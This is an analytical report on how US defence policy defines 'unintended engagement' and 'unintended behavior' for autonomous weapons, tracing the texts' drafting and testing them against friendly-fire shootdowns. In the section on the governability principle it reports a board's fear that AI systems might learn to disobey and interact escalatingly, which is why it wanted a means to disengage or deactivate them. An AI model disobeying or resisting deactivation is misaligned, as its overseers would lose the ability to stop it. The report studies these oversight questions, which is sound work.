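# "Unintended engagement" and "unintended behavior" as grounds for deactivating weapons

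## The two phrases and the documents they come from

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. United States policy has two phrases for when such a weapon does something nobody wanted. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines "unintended engagement" as, roughly, force used against people or things that commanders and operators did not mean to target. The Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles and the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, an international statement that the United States launched in 2023, both use "unintended behavior" without defining it.

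Both phrases concern when someone should stop a weapon, and both would fit many accidents. But they come from different fields and do not cover the same systems. The Pentagon has been under orders since June 2026 to revise the directive.

### How much the operator decides

Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons by what the operator does, and hardly at all by how sophisticated the machine is. The January 2023 edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), bases this classification on target selection, which means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. The glossary does not define "engagement", which ordinarily means a weapon's use of force against a target. A weapon that can select and engage targets by itself after activation is autonomous.

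An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system selects targets and fires on its own, but a person can step in and end engagements, including after a failure, before the damage becomes unacceptable. The obvious use is defending a ship or a base against a salvo of missiles that arrive too fast for a crew to approve each shot. Weapons for that job do not need the senior review required for most other autonomous weapons, provided that they fire at materiel and not at people.

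A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may track, identify and rank those targets, time the shot, and home in on its own. A "fire and forget" missile that locks on after launch also qualifies, because good tactics and procedures make it likely that the only targets within its seeker's reach when the seeker switches on are those the operator selected. Even in this most closely controlled category, then, a weapon may strike something the operator did not select.

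It is less clear how broad a "specific group" can be. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hard case. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. The essay suggests that one might infer from the directive's examples that broad classes, such as "any armored vehicle", are excluded. The glossary states explicitly that a general class of targets, or a particular model of tank, does not count as a specific target group, but this does not settle whether the drones may hunt for the scattered tanks one at a time.

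Real weapons are hard to classify, partly because the two main definitions use different tests. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets alone, and semi-autonomous if people *intend* it to engage only targets an operator has selected. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly run a whole mission unaided, but in 2023 the company's chief executive described a practice in which the operator makes the final decision on each target. Just Security treats this as a potentially autonomous weapon that its users operate as a semi-autonomous one. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that has hunted radar emitters since the early 1990s, arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. The classification of the Turkish Kargu-2 is disputed. After a 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya against convoys and retreating forces, without a data link to an operator, some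 analysts called it fully autonomous, but the manufacturer rejected the label.

The meaning of "unintended" depends on whether the weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon chooses a specific target, so an investigator can compare that choice with what the weapon struck. With an autonomous weapon, no one chooses the individual target, and people express their intentions only in general terms, through the orders they give and the limits they set beforehand.

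### Intent, rules of engagement and two ways of stopping

Two kinds of order convey much of that general intention. Commander's intent is a commander's statement of the purpose of an operation and the result wanted. It lets subordinates act sensibly once the plan has broken down. For example, a company ordered to hold a bridge so that the enemy cannot reinforce a town knows that it should also try to stop the enemy from crossing by boat. Rules of engagement are orders stating when, where and against whom a force may use its weapons. A typical rule might forbid fire within a certain distance of a hospital unless a higher headquarters approves.

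The definition of unintended engagement refers to the law of war, rules of engagement (ROE) and commander's intent. The directive's glossary spells out "ROE" but doesn't define it, and has no entry for commander's intent, so readers have to look to general military doctrine for the meanings of those two terms.

The two verbs that recur wherever "unintended behavior" appears also differ in meaning. To disengage is to break off a current engagement or task while the system stays on, and to deactivate is to switch off the system or its weapon functions. Suppose a ship's automatic gun begins tracking a friendly helicopter in the middle of a missile attack. Either step protects the helicopter, but deactivating the gun leaves the ship without it when the next missile arrives. Deactivating can be the better choice for a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to attack,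 because a munition that has only broken off one attack goes back to searching and may repeat the mistake.

The directive defines neither "disengage" nor "deactivate". "Disengage" appears only once, in the passage that reproduces the AI Ethical Principles. Elsewhere the directive refers to operators who "override" a weapon or "terminate engagements", and it requires clear procedures to activate and deactivate "system functions". The last phrase suggests that deactivation need not mean shutting down the whole machine, though nothing in the text settles the question.

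### Directive 3000.09

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012. The phrase "unintended engagements" was already in that version, whose stated purpose, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it the following week, was to minimize the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to such engagements. Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved the reissue that took effect on January 25, 2023. The timing was bureaucratic, since the department has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, according to Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the new edition. He told Breaking Defense (2023) that the result was "not a major policy change".

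The directive's 2023 definition of an autonomous weapon replaced the 2012 phrase "human operator" with "operator". The meaning is the same, since the glossary defines an operator as a person. But the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing note for members of Congress, still gives the older wording as the directive's. It also presents the definition as one of "lethal" autonomous weapon systems, although the directive's term does not include "lethal" and the policy also covers non-lethal force.

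The directive binds the whole Department of Defense, including the military departments, the Joint Staff and the combatant commands, and it applies from a weapon's design through to its use in the field. It is internal policy, not a statute. It does not apply to the CIA or allied forces, and it affects manufacturers only through what the Pentagon requires of the products it buys. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has so far mostly added reporting requirements. According to the Congressional Research Service, the secretary must notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons for it, and a law for fiscal year 2026 requires notice of any waiver. The directive does not ban any type of weapon, although news reports have sometimes suggested that it does.

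Its exclusions are considerable. It does not apply to:

- autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities
- unarmed platforms
- unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator guides manually, for instance by wire or laser
- mines and unexploded ordnance
- systems that are not weapon systems

Horowitz added that it does not cover the science and technology phase either, meaning lab work, pre-prototypes and field experiments. In 2023, some of the most advanced autonomous programs were still in that phase, including the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft.

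Under this list, the directive does not apply to a sea mine that explodes under a neutral ferry, even though nobody meant to hit the ferry. Targeting software is a more contested case. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that people still read the definition as if it described only the drone or the missile. It argues that software that combines sensor data and assigns targets to many drones at once will soon select and engage targets in the directive's sense, and that the definition should explicitly cover it. If the Pentagon accepted that, the directive's rules on failures and unintended engagements would apply to a bad target assignment by such software, whichever drone carried it out.

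### The Ethical Principles and the Political Declaration

The secretary of defense adopted the AI Ethical Principles in a memorandum of February 21, 2020. The five principles are headed responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The phrase "unintended behavior" appears in the last, whose wording changed during drafting. In the adopted version, the department is to build AI with, among other things, "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

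The principles bind the department and its personnel and apply to its AI capabilities in general, from software that schedules aircraft maintenance to missiles. The 2023 directive made them an explicit part of weapons approval. It reproduces all five and requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with them. Where a weapon needs senior review, the reviewing officials must verify that there are plans for this before formal development, and verify consistency again before fielding. A separate condition for fielding, which contains nearly the same phrase, is that testing has shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct "unintended system behaviors".

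The two scopes overlap, but neither contains the other. The directive covers autonomy in weapons whether or not it involves AI, while the principles cover AI, including AI outside weapons. An AI-guided loitering munition falls under both. A radar-homing munition that follows simple fixed rules can cause an unintended engagement, but a principle about AI capabilities does not obviously apply to it. An AI cyber tool that spreads into the wrong network falls under the principles but not the directive, which excludes cyberspace capabilities.

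The phrases' different origins are just as important. "Unintended engagement" comes from weapon safety. In the directive it appears alongside failure rates, anti-tamper mechanisms and Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, and it describes a use of force, in which something or someone comes under attack. "Unintended behavior" comes from AI ethics and describes how a system acts, whether or not it fires. A drone that strays from its assigned area and circles harmlessly over a village shows unintended behavior but engages nothing. If a tired operator types in the wrong coordinates, a munition that works exactly as built may hit people no one meant to target. The directive covers this second accident, because it lists human error among the causes of failure, but it would be strange to describe the accident as unintended behavior by the munition.

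The Political Declaration brought the language of the governability principle to other countries. The State Department published a first version in February 2023 and, on November 9 of that year, the version that states have since endorsed. It covers military AI and autonomy broadly, not only weapons. Endorsement is a political commitment, not a legal one. The Declaration doesn't prohibit any category of weapon, and it sets up no inspections or penalties. Fifty-eight states had endorsed it as of November 27, 2024. The Congressional Research Service still gave that count in March 2026, but it may be out of date.

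### Which text is in force

On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). The memorandum, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to issue an update to Directive 3000.09 and requires it to review the directive every year from then on. The memorandum refers to the "Secretary of War" because the Department of Defense has used Department of War as a secondary name since September 2025.

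It is uncertain whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Just Security still described the update as pending on July 24, and there is no firm evidence after that date. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on December 2, covers the Pentagon's planned headquarters for drones and robotic weapons. It does not mention the directive, but that omission does not show whether the update was issued. Part of the new policy may also be secret, since the president ordered a classified annex to the memorandum on the same 90-day schedule.

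The January 2023 wording is therefore the last confirmed text, and its definitions may have changed since. Anyone who relies on them should first check the website of the Pentagon's Directives Division, where the department releases the directive to the public. Congress must also receive notice within 30 days of a change, so such a notice would be another sign of one. If a new edition exists, it has replaced the 2023 wording.

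The memorandum gives few clues to what a new edition would contain. The update has to respect the chain of command and fit a general policy of faster adoption, which includes removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The policy also calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and a separate clause limits vendors' power to disable it. Controllability here means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed, which is close to the governability principle without the word "unintended". These provisions leave the drafters free to keep or change the definition of an unintended engagement.

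Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on June 12 to warn that an update that significantly weakened safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian harm, as reported in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Gallego (2026) also asked how the new text would guard against friendly-fire incidents. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill for fiscal year 2027 that would write the directive's existing review process into law. The bill would also set up a repository for data on system failures, unintended behavior and near misses, as described by Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, and passage was uncertain that summer. A law like the Senate committee's draft would prevent the department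 from rewriting the review process alone and require officials to record "unintended behavior."

The annual review may matter more in the long run than whether the deadline was missed. CSIS calls it the directive's first fixed revision cycle, although an earlier ten-year rule produced the 2023 edition. A definition that could once stand for a decade may now change every year, so an incident report will have to state which edition it applies.

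NSPM-11 does not name the Ethical Principles. The only policy it expressly rescinds is National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's 2024 order on AI, along with the guidance that accompanied it. The principles date from Trump's first term, so on paper they stand, at least for weapons, for as long as the 2023 directive does. There are signs that support for them has weakened. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, which Liang reads as implying a reassessment of earlier departmental restraints. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan, which the directive cites alongside the principles, were incomplete as of April 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026)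 recounts that the office in charge had filled three of its ten authorized positions as of February, and that its working council had not met between late 2024 and August 2025. The understaffing does not repeal the principles, but it does mean that few people are working on turning a phrase like "unintended behavior" into something a weapons program can test.

There is even less evidence that the United States still stands by the Declaration. NSPM-11 does not name it either. The Congressional Research Service listed it in March 2026 without mentioning an American withdrawal, but that is much weaker evidence than an endorsement by the current administration. Because the commitment is only political, a government that had lost interest could stop acting on it without announcing anything.

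## What counts as an unintended engagement

Directive 3000.09 defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or things that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. The definition also includes collateral damage, the incidental harm that an attack on a military target does to civilians or civilian objects, once it exceeds certain limits. The definition doesn't mention software, autonomy or malfunction, so on its own it would fit a sentry who shoots a comrade in the dark. Only the scope of the directive confines it to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

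This sentence did not change from the 2012 edition until the January 2023 reissue, when the Department of Defense altered two phrases. A 2017 amendment updated only titles and references. Anyone classifying an incident from before the reissue therefore needs the 2012 text.

| Element | 2012 wording | 2023 wording | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | "use of force resulting in damage to persons or objects" | "use of force against persons or objects" | A shot that misses can count; harm to bystanders no longer counts by itself |
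| Who intends | "that human operators did not intend" | "that commanders or operators did not intend" | A commander's intention about targets counts too |
| Targets | "to be the targets of U.S. military operations" | Same | None |
| Collateral damage | "including unacceptable levels of collateral damage" | Same | The words fit the first half less well than before |
| Limits | "beyond those consistent with the law of war, ROE, and commander's intent" | Same | None |

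### Force without damage

The Department of Defense directive uses "force" to cover lethal and non-lethal, kinetic and non-kinetic force. The 2012 edition gave some forms of electronic attack as an example of non-lethal, non-kinetic force. A weapon that jams a neutral ship's radar therefore uses force against the ship. Tracking the ship or putting it on a target list does not count as force.

The removal of "resulting in damage to" is the more important of the two edits, as a friendly-fire incident in the Red Sea shows. One night in December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman against drones and cruise missiles from the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, while several of the carrier's F/A-18 Super Hornet jets were in the air. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), an account of the Navy's investigation, the cruiser fired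 one missile at each of two of these jets, about a minute apart. The first missile hit, after both crew members had ejected. The second crew lit their afterburners, saw the missile's motor burn out, and felt their aircraft shake as the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them and exploded in the water. The cruiser had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire on it.

Setting aside for now whether the cruiser's crew "intended" to hit these jets, the first one meets the rest of the first half of the definition in both editions. The second was undamaged, so only the 2023 wording covers it. Neither edition covers the third, because nobody used force.

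The 2023 wording gives the clearly better result for the second jet. A missile that narrowly misses a friendly aircraft has the same causes as one that hits, and an office that counts accidents to prevent them needs to count both. The same argument applies to the third jet, but the directive has no term for an engagement that almost began. The ordinary term "near miss" adds to the confusion, because U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) applies it to the second jet, which may be a full unintended engagement under the 2023 wording. Anyone who collects data on near misses should specify whether the term includes shots that missed.

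Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, objected to the edit in its 2023 review of the directive. It argued that the old text covered any unintended harm, while the new text seems to cover only force against the wrong target. On that reading, the new text would not cover a weapon that hurt civilians by damaging civilian infrastructure. But at a briefing for civil society groups on January 30, 2023, an unnamed Pentagon official had said the edit was meant to broaden the term to include anything a weapon targeted that it was not supposed to target.

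Each side is partly right, because the department made two changes at once. Deleting the reference to damage adds missed shots and jamming to the definition. Replacing it with "against" excludes people and things that the weapon harmed but that no person or machine had aimed it at. Human Rights Watch overstates the loss, though, by quoting the definition without its second half, which still covers collateral damage beyond the limits, including damage to power stations and water mains. The 2023 edition also added a requirement that the design and concept of employment of weapons needing senior review account for risks to "non-targets". *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023), a line-by-line commentary by the man who led the drafting of the 2012 directive, calls this an important addition. The commentary covers only the changes Paul Scharre thought most significant, and it does not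 discuss the new definition of an unintended engagement.

The 2023 wording excludes a fairly small class of accidents that the 2012 wording covered. Suppose an interceptor misses an enemy drone, falls on a village and destroys an empty barn. The crew never aimed at the barn, and one barn is probably within the limits for collateral damage. Taken literally, the 2012 wording made this an unintended engagement because force damaged an object that no operator had intended as a target, but the 2023 wording does not. Neither version covers a missile that launches by itself and falls into an empty stretch of sea, because no person or object is hit. That is an odd result for a policy about weapon safety, although the launch would certainly be a failure in the directive's sense.

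### Commanders or operators

The other edit replaced "human operators" with "commanders or operators". *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* argues that, at a time when autonomous technologies are developing, deleting "human" changes the meaning. It makes this argument about the parallel edit to the definition of an autonomous weapon, but the argument would also apply here. Scharre jokingly dismisses the worry about bots controlling bots, and the argument isn't convincing in either place, since an operator is by definition a person.

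Adding commanders has more effect. The operator of an autonomous weapon may do little more than switch it on, while a commander some distance away has decided what it is for. Suppose a commander wants a loitering munition to attack rocket launchers, but the operator mishears and sets it to attack trucks, and it destroys one. Under the 2012 wording, only the operator's intention about targets counted, and the operator did intend to hit trucks. Only the second half of the old definition referred to commander's intent, whereas the new wording lets the commander's intention count in both halves.

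The definition does not settle whether an engagement is unintended when the commander and the operator disagree. "Commanders or operators did not intend" can mean that neither of them intended the target, or that at least one of them did not. The engagement of the truck is unintended only under the second interpretation. That interpretation suits the policy better, since the department presumably added commanders so that a strike they never wanted would count as unintended. But it also has the awkward consequence that an operator who deliberately fires on something the commander has put off limits would cause an "unintended" engagement, which most people would call disobedience.

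The plural "commanders" is also not limited to any rank. On the night of the shootdown, the captain of the Gettysburg decided to engage, but nothing suggests that the admiral in charge of the carrier's strike group, or anyone above him, wanted American jets shot down. If it is enough that a commander at any level did not intend an engagement, it can count as unintended even when everyone on the firing ship intended it.

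The words "U.S. military operations" limit the definition to American force. It can cover an American battery that shoots down an ally's aircraft, but not an allied battery that shoots down an American one. The phrase is also broader than "the target of this attack", so hitting the wrong enemy may not count as an unintended engagement.

### Collateral damage

Suppose a commander approves a strike on an ammunition depot, knowing that the blast will break windows in the nearest houses and may injure people inside. The strike goes as planned and injures two of them. In everyday English, those injuries are unintended harm, but the strike is not an unintended engagement if they are within the limits.

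The puzzle goes away because the directive uses "unintended" to describe the choice of target, and the people in the houses were never targets. Their injuries were a side effect that the commander foresaw and accepted. Philosophers have long disputed how much the difference between intending harm and foreseeing it matters morally. The exclusion also has a simpler, practical basis, because the law of war allows some incidental harm. If all of it counted as unintended engagement, a large share of lawful strikes in towns would be classified as accidents, and a policy of minimizing unintended engagements would become a policy against attacking at all.

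Harm has to be consistent with the law of war, the rules of engagement *and* commander's intent, so the strictest of the three sets the limit. For the depot, the law might allow the loss of several houses, while the rules of engagement might forbid any strike likely to destroy one. The commander might want the town's goodwill and therefore no serious damage. Destroying a single house would then be lawful but would still make the strike an unintended engagement. Rules of engagement and commander's intent normally restrict force further than the law does, so the other possible reading of the sentence, that damage must exceed all three limits to count, would make it unnecessary to mention them.

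The legal limit fits the definition poorly. The law's proportionality rule prohibits an attack if the attacker expects incidental harm that is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. The rule depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, while the directive refers to levels of damage, which seems to mean the actual result. Suppose a targeted depot held ten times the explosives anyone had reason to suspect, and the blast flattened a street. The attack may well have been lawful, but it would still count as an unintended engagement because the commander never meant to permit damage on that scale. For honest mistakes of this kind, commander's intent will often matter more than the law in determining whether an engagement was unintended.

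The term can also cover harm that a commander foresaw and approved. If a commander knowingly accepts excessive civilian deaths in order to destroy the depot, the directive calls the result an unintended engagement because it goes beyond what the law of war allows. A commander who deliberately aims at the civilians has made them the intended targets, so the event seems to fall outside the definition. It is a war crime, and other rules deal with it. The term is therefore a poor guide to blame, because its definition compares the event partly with what people intended and partly with what they were allowed to do.

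The 2023 edit also left the grammar slightly broken. The word "including" makes excessive collateral damage an example of what the first half describes. That worked in 2012, when the first half covered bystanders who suffered damage. The 2023 version of the first half doesn't cover them, because the force was not used "against" them. The department presumably meant to keep covering such damage, so it is sensible to read "including" as "and also".

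### Intending to hit this object, or to hit an enemy missile

The definition of an unintended engagement has two possible readings. On the object reading, an engagement is unintended when the weapon strikes something other than what the crew chose. On the description reading, it is unintended when the thing struck is not what the crew took it for. The Gettysburg's engagement was unintended only on the description reading. The crew hit the contact they had picked out on their screens, but it was an American jet that they had mistaken for an enemy missile.

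Three shootdowns show how much depends on this. Only the last happened under the 2023 text, and the first two predate the directive itself, so they serve here as tests of its wording. People decided to fire in all three, but the weapons are still relevant because the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot both have modes with varying levels of autonomy, as Scharre notes.

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew believed they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter descending toward the ship. The official American investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing and transmitting a civilian transponder signal. Crew members under stress had reported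 the opposite to the captain, and Fogarty thought the captain might have held fire if he had relied on the system's data alone. The Pentagon accepted that he had acted reasonably on what he was told and disciplined no one.

On March 23, 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base and killed its two crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams. The Patriot's computer had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The soldiers had about a minute to decide, got no reply when they queried the aircraft's identity, and fired in self-defense. The British board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. It also found that the soldiers had followed their rules of engagement and the computer had applied its criteria as programmed. The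 board thought those criteria were too broad because they were based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of those Iraq was known to have.

The Gettysburg's crew had also identified the first Super Hornet as a Houthi anti-ship missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. People aboard believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. In this case, the investigators blamed the captain. They judged his decision wrong given all the information available to him, and the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* quotes them as calling it "neither reasonable nor prudent". (The War Zone prints "responsible" instead of "reasonable", apparently by mistake, since Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*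 (2025) also has "reasonable".) The Navy relieved him of command in January 2025.

On the object reading, none of these was an unintended engagement, because each missile went to the aircraft the crew had selected. On the description reading, all three were, even though each crew meant to fire at that aircraft. The inquiries found reasonable conduct in one case, compliance with the rules in another and bad judgment in the third, but these differences don't affect the classification.

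The description reading is better supported. A definition of unintended engagement that left out an airliner mistaken for a fighter would miss the accident that people most fear from such weapons. The text also supports this reading. The glossary lists decoys and spoofing among the causes of failure, and it explains the duty to minimize failure in terms of reducing unintended engagements. A decoy works by getting a crew or a weapon to choose the wrong object, so on the object reading a successful decoy would hardly ever lead to an unintended engagement, and listing it would make little sense. The definition of target selection also changed, from the "determination" that a target is to be engaged in 2012 to the "identification" of a target for engagement in 2023. This fits the description reading, since an identification can be mistaken in a way that a bare decision cannot, but it is weaker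 evidence because the department may have had other reasons for the edit.

Under the description reading, it is hard to decide which description counts. The Patriot's crew meant to hit an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, but they also meant to hit a contact that met the computer's criteria, and the Tornado fit only the second description. If the description comes from the machine's settings, almost any engagement within those settings counts as intended. A description drawn from the war as a whole, such as "the enemy", is also too broad, because it counts a hit on any hostile object as intended, whatever the commander wanted from the attack. The choice is easy for the three shootdowns, because nobody on the American side would have fired knowing what the aircraft was. Asking whether they would still have fired if they had known is probably the most useful test an investigator has.

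The definition is less helpful when a weapon hits the wrong enemy target. Suppose an operator selects a formation of enemy tanks on the eastern road, but the munition strays and destroys an enemy tank of the same model, also a lawful target, on the western road. On the description reading, the engagement was intended because the operator meant to hit something that fit the description "enemy tank". On the object reading, it was unintended because the operator had chosen other tanks. The phrase "targets of U.S. military operations" supports calling it intended, since American forces presumably meant to destroy every tank in that army. But the commander may have had a reason not to attack on the western road. The tank crews there may have been about to surrender, or a friendly patrol may have been nearby.

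For a semi-autonomous weapon, the attack on the western tank is better seen as an unintended engagement. Such a weapon is supposed to attack only what an operator has selected, and naming a model of tank is too broad to count as selecting a target. If the weapon could attack any tank of that model, it would differ little from an autonomous one. The 2012 edition had a similar rule, which required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if they lost communications, they would not attack targets that no authorized operator had selected. The 2023 edition has no equivalent sentence, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still supports the same conclusion.

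The object reading counts the strike on the western tank as unintended but not the strike on the airliner, and the description reading does the reverse, so an investigator needs both. An engagement by a semi-autonomous weapon was intended only if the weapon struck something the operator had selected and the operator had identified it correctly. The first condition does not apply to an autonomous weapon, since no person selected the individual target. If a commander sends one to destroy enemy armor on both roads, striking the western tank is within the instructions and does not count as a mismatch. Whether an engagement was intended then depends on how the people in charge described what they wanted, and on how much of that description they managed to give the machine.

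### Failure

The directive's other main term for things going wrong is "failure", which describes a condition of the system rather than a use of force, as "unintended engagement" does. The glossary defines a failure as an actual or perceived loss or degradation of intended functionality, or an inability of the system to perform as intended or designed. It gives a long and expressly incomplete list of possible causes, including malfunctions, coding errors, jamming, human error and unanticipated situations on the battlefield.

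Many failures produce no engagement, as when a missile will not leave its launcher or a drone loses its data link and lands in a field. If an operator wrongly believes that a weapon's targeting has gone astray, that also counts as a failure under the directive, even though the weapon is working perfectly. Failing to notice a real failure is more dangerous, and this happened on the Gettysburg. The cruiser's equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had broken down repeatedly in the preceding weeks, and the sailors on watch that night did not know that it was not working, according to The War Zone. Link 16, the military data network that shares aircraft positions, had been down for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times. Both failures existed before anyone fired, and they would have counted as failures even if no one had. One Navy officer told reporters that the fault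 in the identification equipment turned out to affect ships across the fleet, and another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis since the incident.

The directive's definition of an unintended engagement does not require a failure. It would cover a guided bomb that flies exactly where its operator sent it and destroys a truck that turns out to belong to an ally. But in 2012 the Federation of American Scientists described an unintended engagement as the result of a failure. The directive's statement of purpose encourages this reading, since it refers to failures "that could lead to unintended engagements".

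Whether the bomb's case also involves a failure depends on what "the system" includes. If it includes only the hardware and software, nothing failed. If it also includes the people, the operator's error made the system fail to perform as intended, and the mention of human error among the causes gives that view some support. The Vincennes raises the same question, because its radar worked but its crew misreported what it showed. In the Tornado case, the Patriot's classification software performed as designed, but not as intended if it was meant to tell missiles from friendly jets. Because the glossary's wording is "intended or designed", a lawyer could argue either side. It is safest for an incident report to record separately whether force was used against something nobody meant to target and whether any part of the system had stopped working as it should.

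The 2023 edition also ties the terms together in a new sentence. It explains that minimizing failure means reducing the likelihood and harm of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission's objectives, and that it does not mean "never engaging targets". Scharre takes this to mean that the department does not expect zero failures. The directive does not quantify "acceptable". The new sentence also shifts the duty to minimize failure toward preventing unintended engagements. If a gun jams while a missile is approaching, the failure is serious and the ship may be lost, but the gun has not engaged anything by mistake. Under this sentence, only the reference to mission objectives gives designers a reason to worry about such a failure.

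## What "unintended behavior" could mean

"Unintended behavior" has no definition, unlike "unintended engagement", which has a flawed one. The phrase goes back to the *AI Principles* that the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside technology experts, proposed to the Pentagon in October 2019. The proposal's supporting volume has a 17-term glossary that omits the phrase, as does the glossary of Directive 3000.09. The final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* gives working definitions only of artificial intelligence and autonomy. Readers have to infer the phrase's meaning from its drafting history and the words around it.

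### How the wording changed

Jim Mattis, then secretary of defense, asked the board for ethical principles in 2018. *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (Klare, 2019) reports that he did so after some 4,000 Google employees petitioned against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to identify suspected militants with AI. The board kept five of its 25 draft principles, according to Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check*. The fifth, headed "governable", changed at almost every stage.

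| Text | What to detect and avoid | Means of stopping | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board's draft, 2019 | "unintended harm or disruption" | "disengage or deactivate" | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" |
| Board's final proposal, October 2019 | Same | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | Same |
| Adopted principle, February 2020 | "unintended consequences" | "the ability to disengage or deactivate" | "unintended behavior" |
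| Declaration, February 2023 | Same | Same | Same |
| Declaration, November 2023 | Same | "the ability to respond, for example by disengaging or deactivating" | Same |

Read literally, the draft made the AI systems themselves responsible for shutting down whatever had gone wrong. Breaking Defense's *Ethical AI For War?* (2019) took it as a call for machines that diagnose their own faults, which was beyond the AI of the time. Milo Medin, a board member from Google, said the draft had also allowed a person to shut a system down, but that his colleague Danny Hillis "felt very strongly" that the word "human" should appear. Klare reports that some members thought the draft left too much to chance. Medin wanted automatic shutdown as well, but did not think it needed AI. Ordinary software with fixed rules could monitor the less predictable system, or hardware could make certain actions physically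 impossible, like the gear that kept early fighter planes from shooting off their own propellers. The final proposal therefore allowed either a person or a machine to stop the system.

The board also considered a stricter rule requiring that every AI system can be disabled completely. A footnote in the supporting volume gives its reasoning. Members worried that rival AI systems might react to each other in a "flash crash", a market collapse that automated trading can cause within minutes, and they thought it "not unreasonable" to fear that systems might learn to disobey. They did not adopt the rule because the military already uses weapons without AI that nobody can switch off or call back after a certain point, and a higher bar for AI might have constrained the military. The board kept a general phrase, although the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, had proposed to it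 the much more concrete rule that autonomous systems should deactivate automatically when they lose contact with their operators.

Mark Esper, Mattis's successor, adopted a shorter text in February 2020. The U.S. Department of Defense's announcement, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, credits the board but doesn't explain why the wording changed. Replacing the board's "should" with "will" made the principle firmer, and replacing "harm or disruption" with "consequences" made it broader, since an unintended consequence may be harmless or even welcome. The adopted text also omits "human or automated", so it is closer to the draft than to the board's final version. It still permits both human and automatic shutdown, but no longer mentions the automatic kind.

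The loss of "escalatory" matters because it was the clause's only example of unintended behavior, even though the literal scope stayed the same because "or other" already covered every other kind. The board's explanation warns of unintended interactions with an adversary's systems and the escalation they might cause, and Klare read the principle as bearing on commanders' ability to keep a crisis, especially a nuclear one, from escalating. Someone who reads only the 2020 text cannot tell that escalation was a particular concern. One guess is that the word was dropped because it seemed odd in a principle that also covers maintenance and personnel software.

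The State Department's first Declaration, reproduced in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, kept the clause almost intact in February 2023. It went back to "should" and made clear that states should build the ability to deactivate systems into the AI capabilities themselves. (The 2020 sentence can also mean that the Defense Department has this ability.) It added that states should adopt "other appropriate safeguards" against serious failures, which made the ability to deactivate systems the minimum safeguard.

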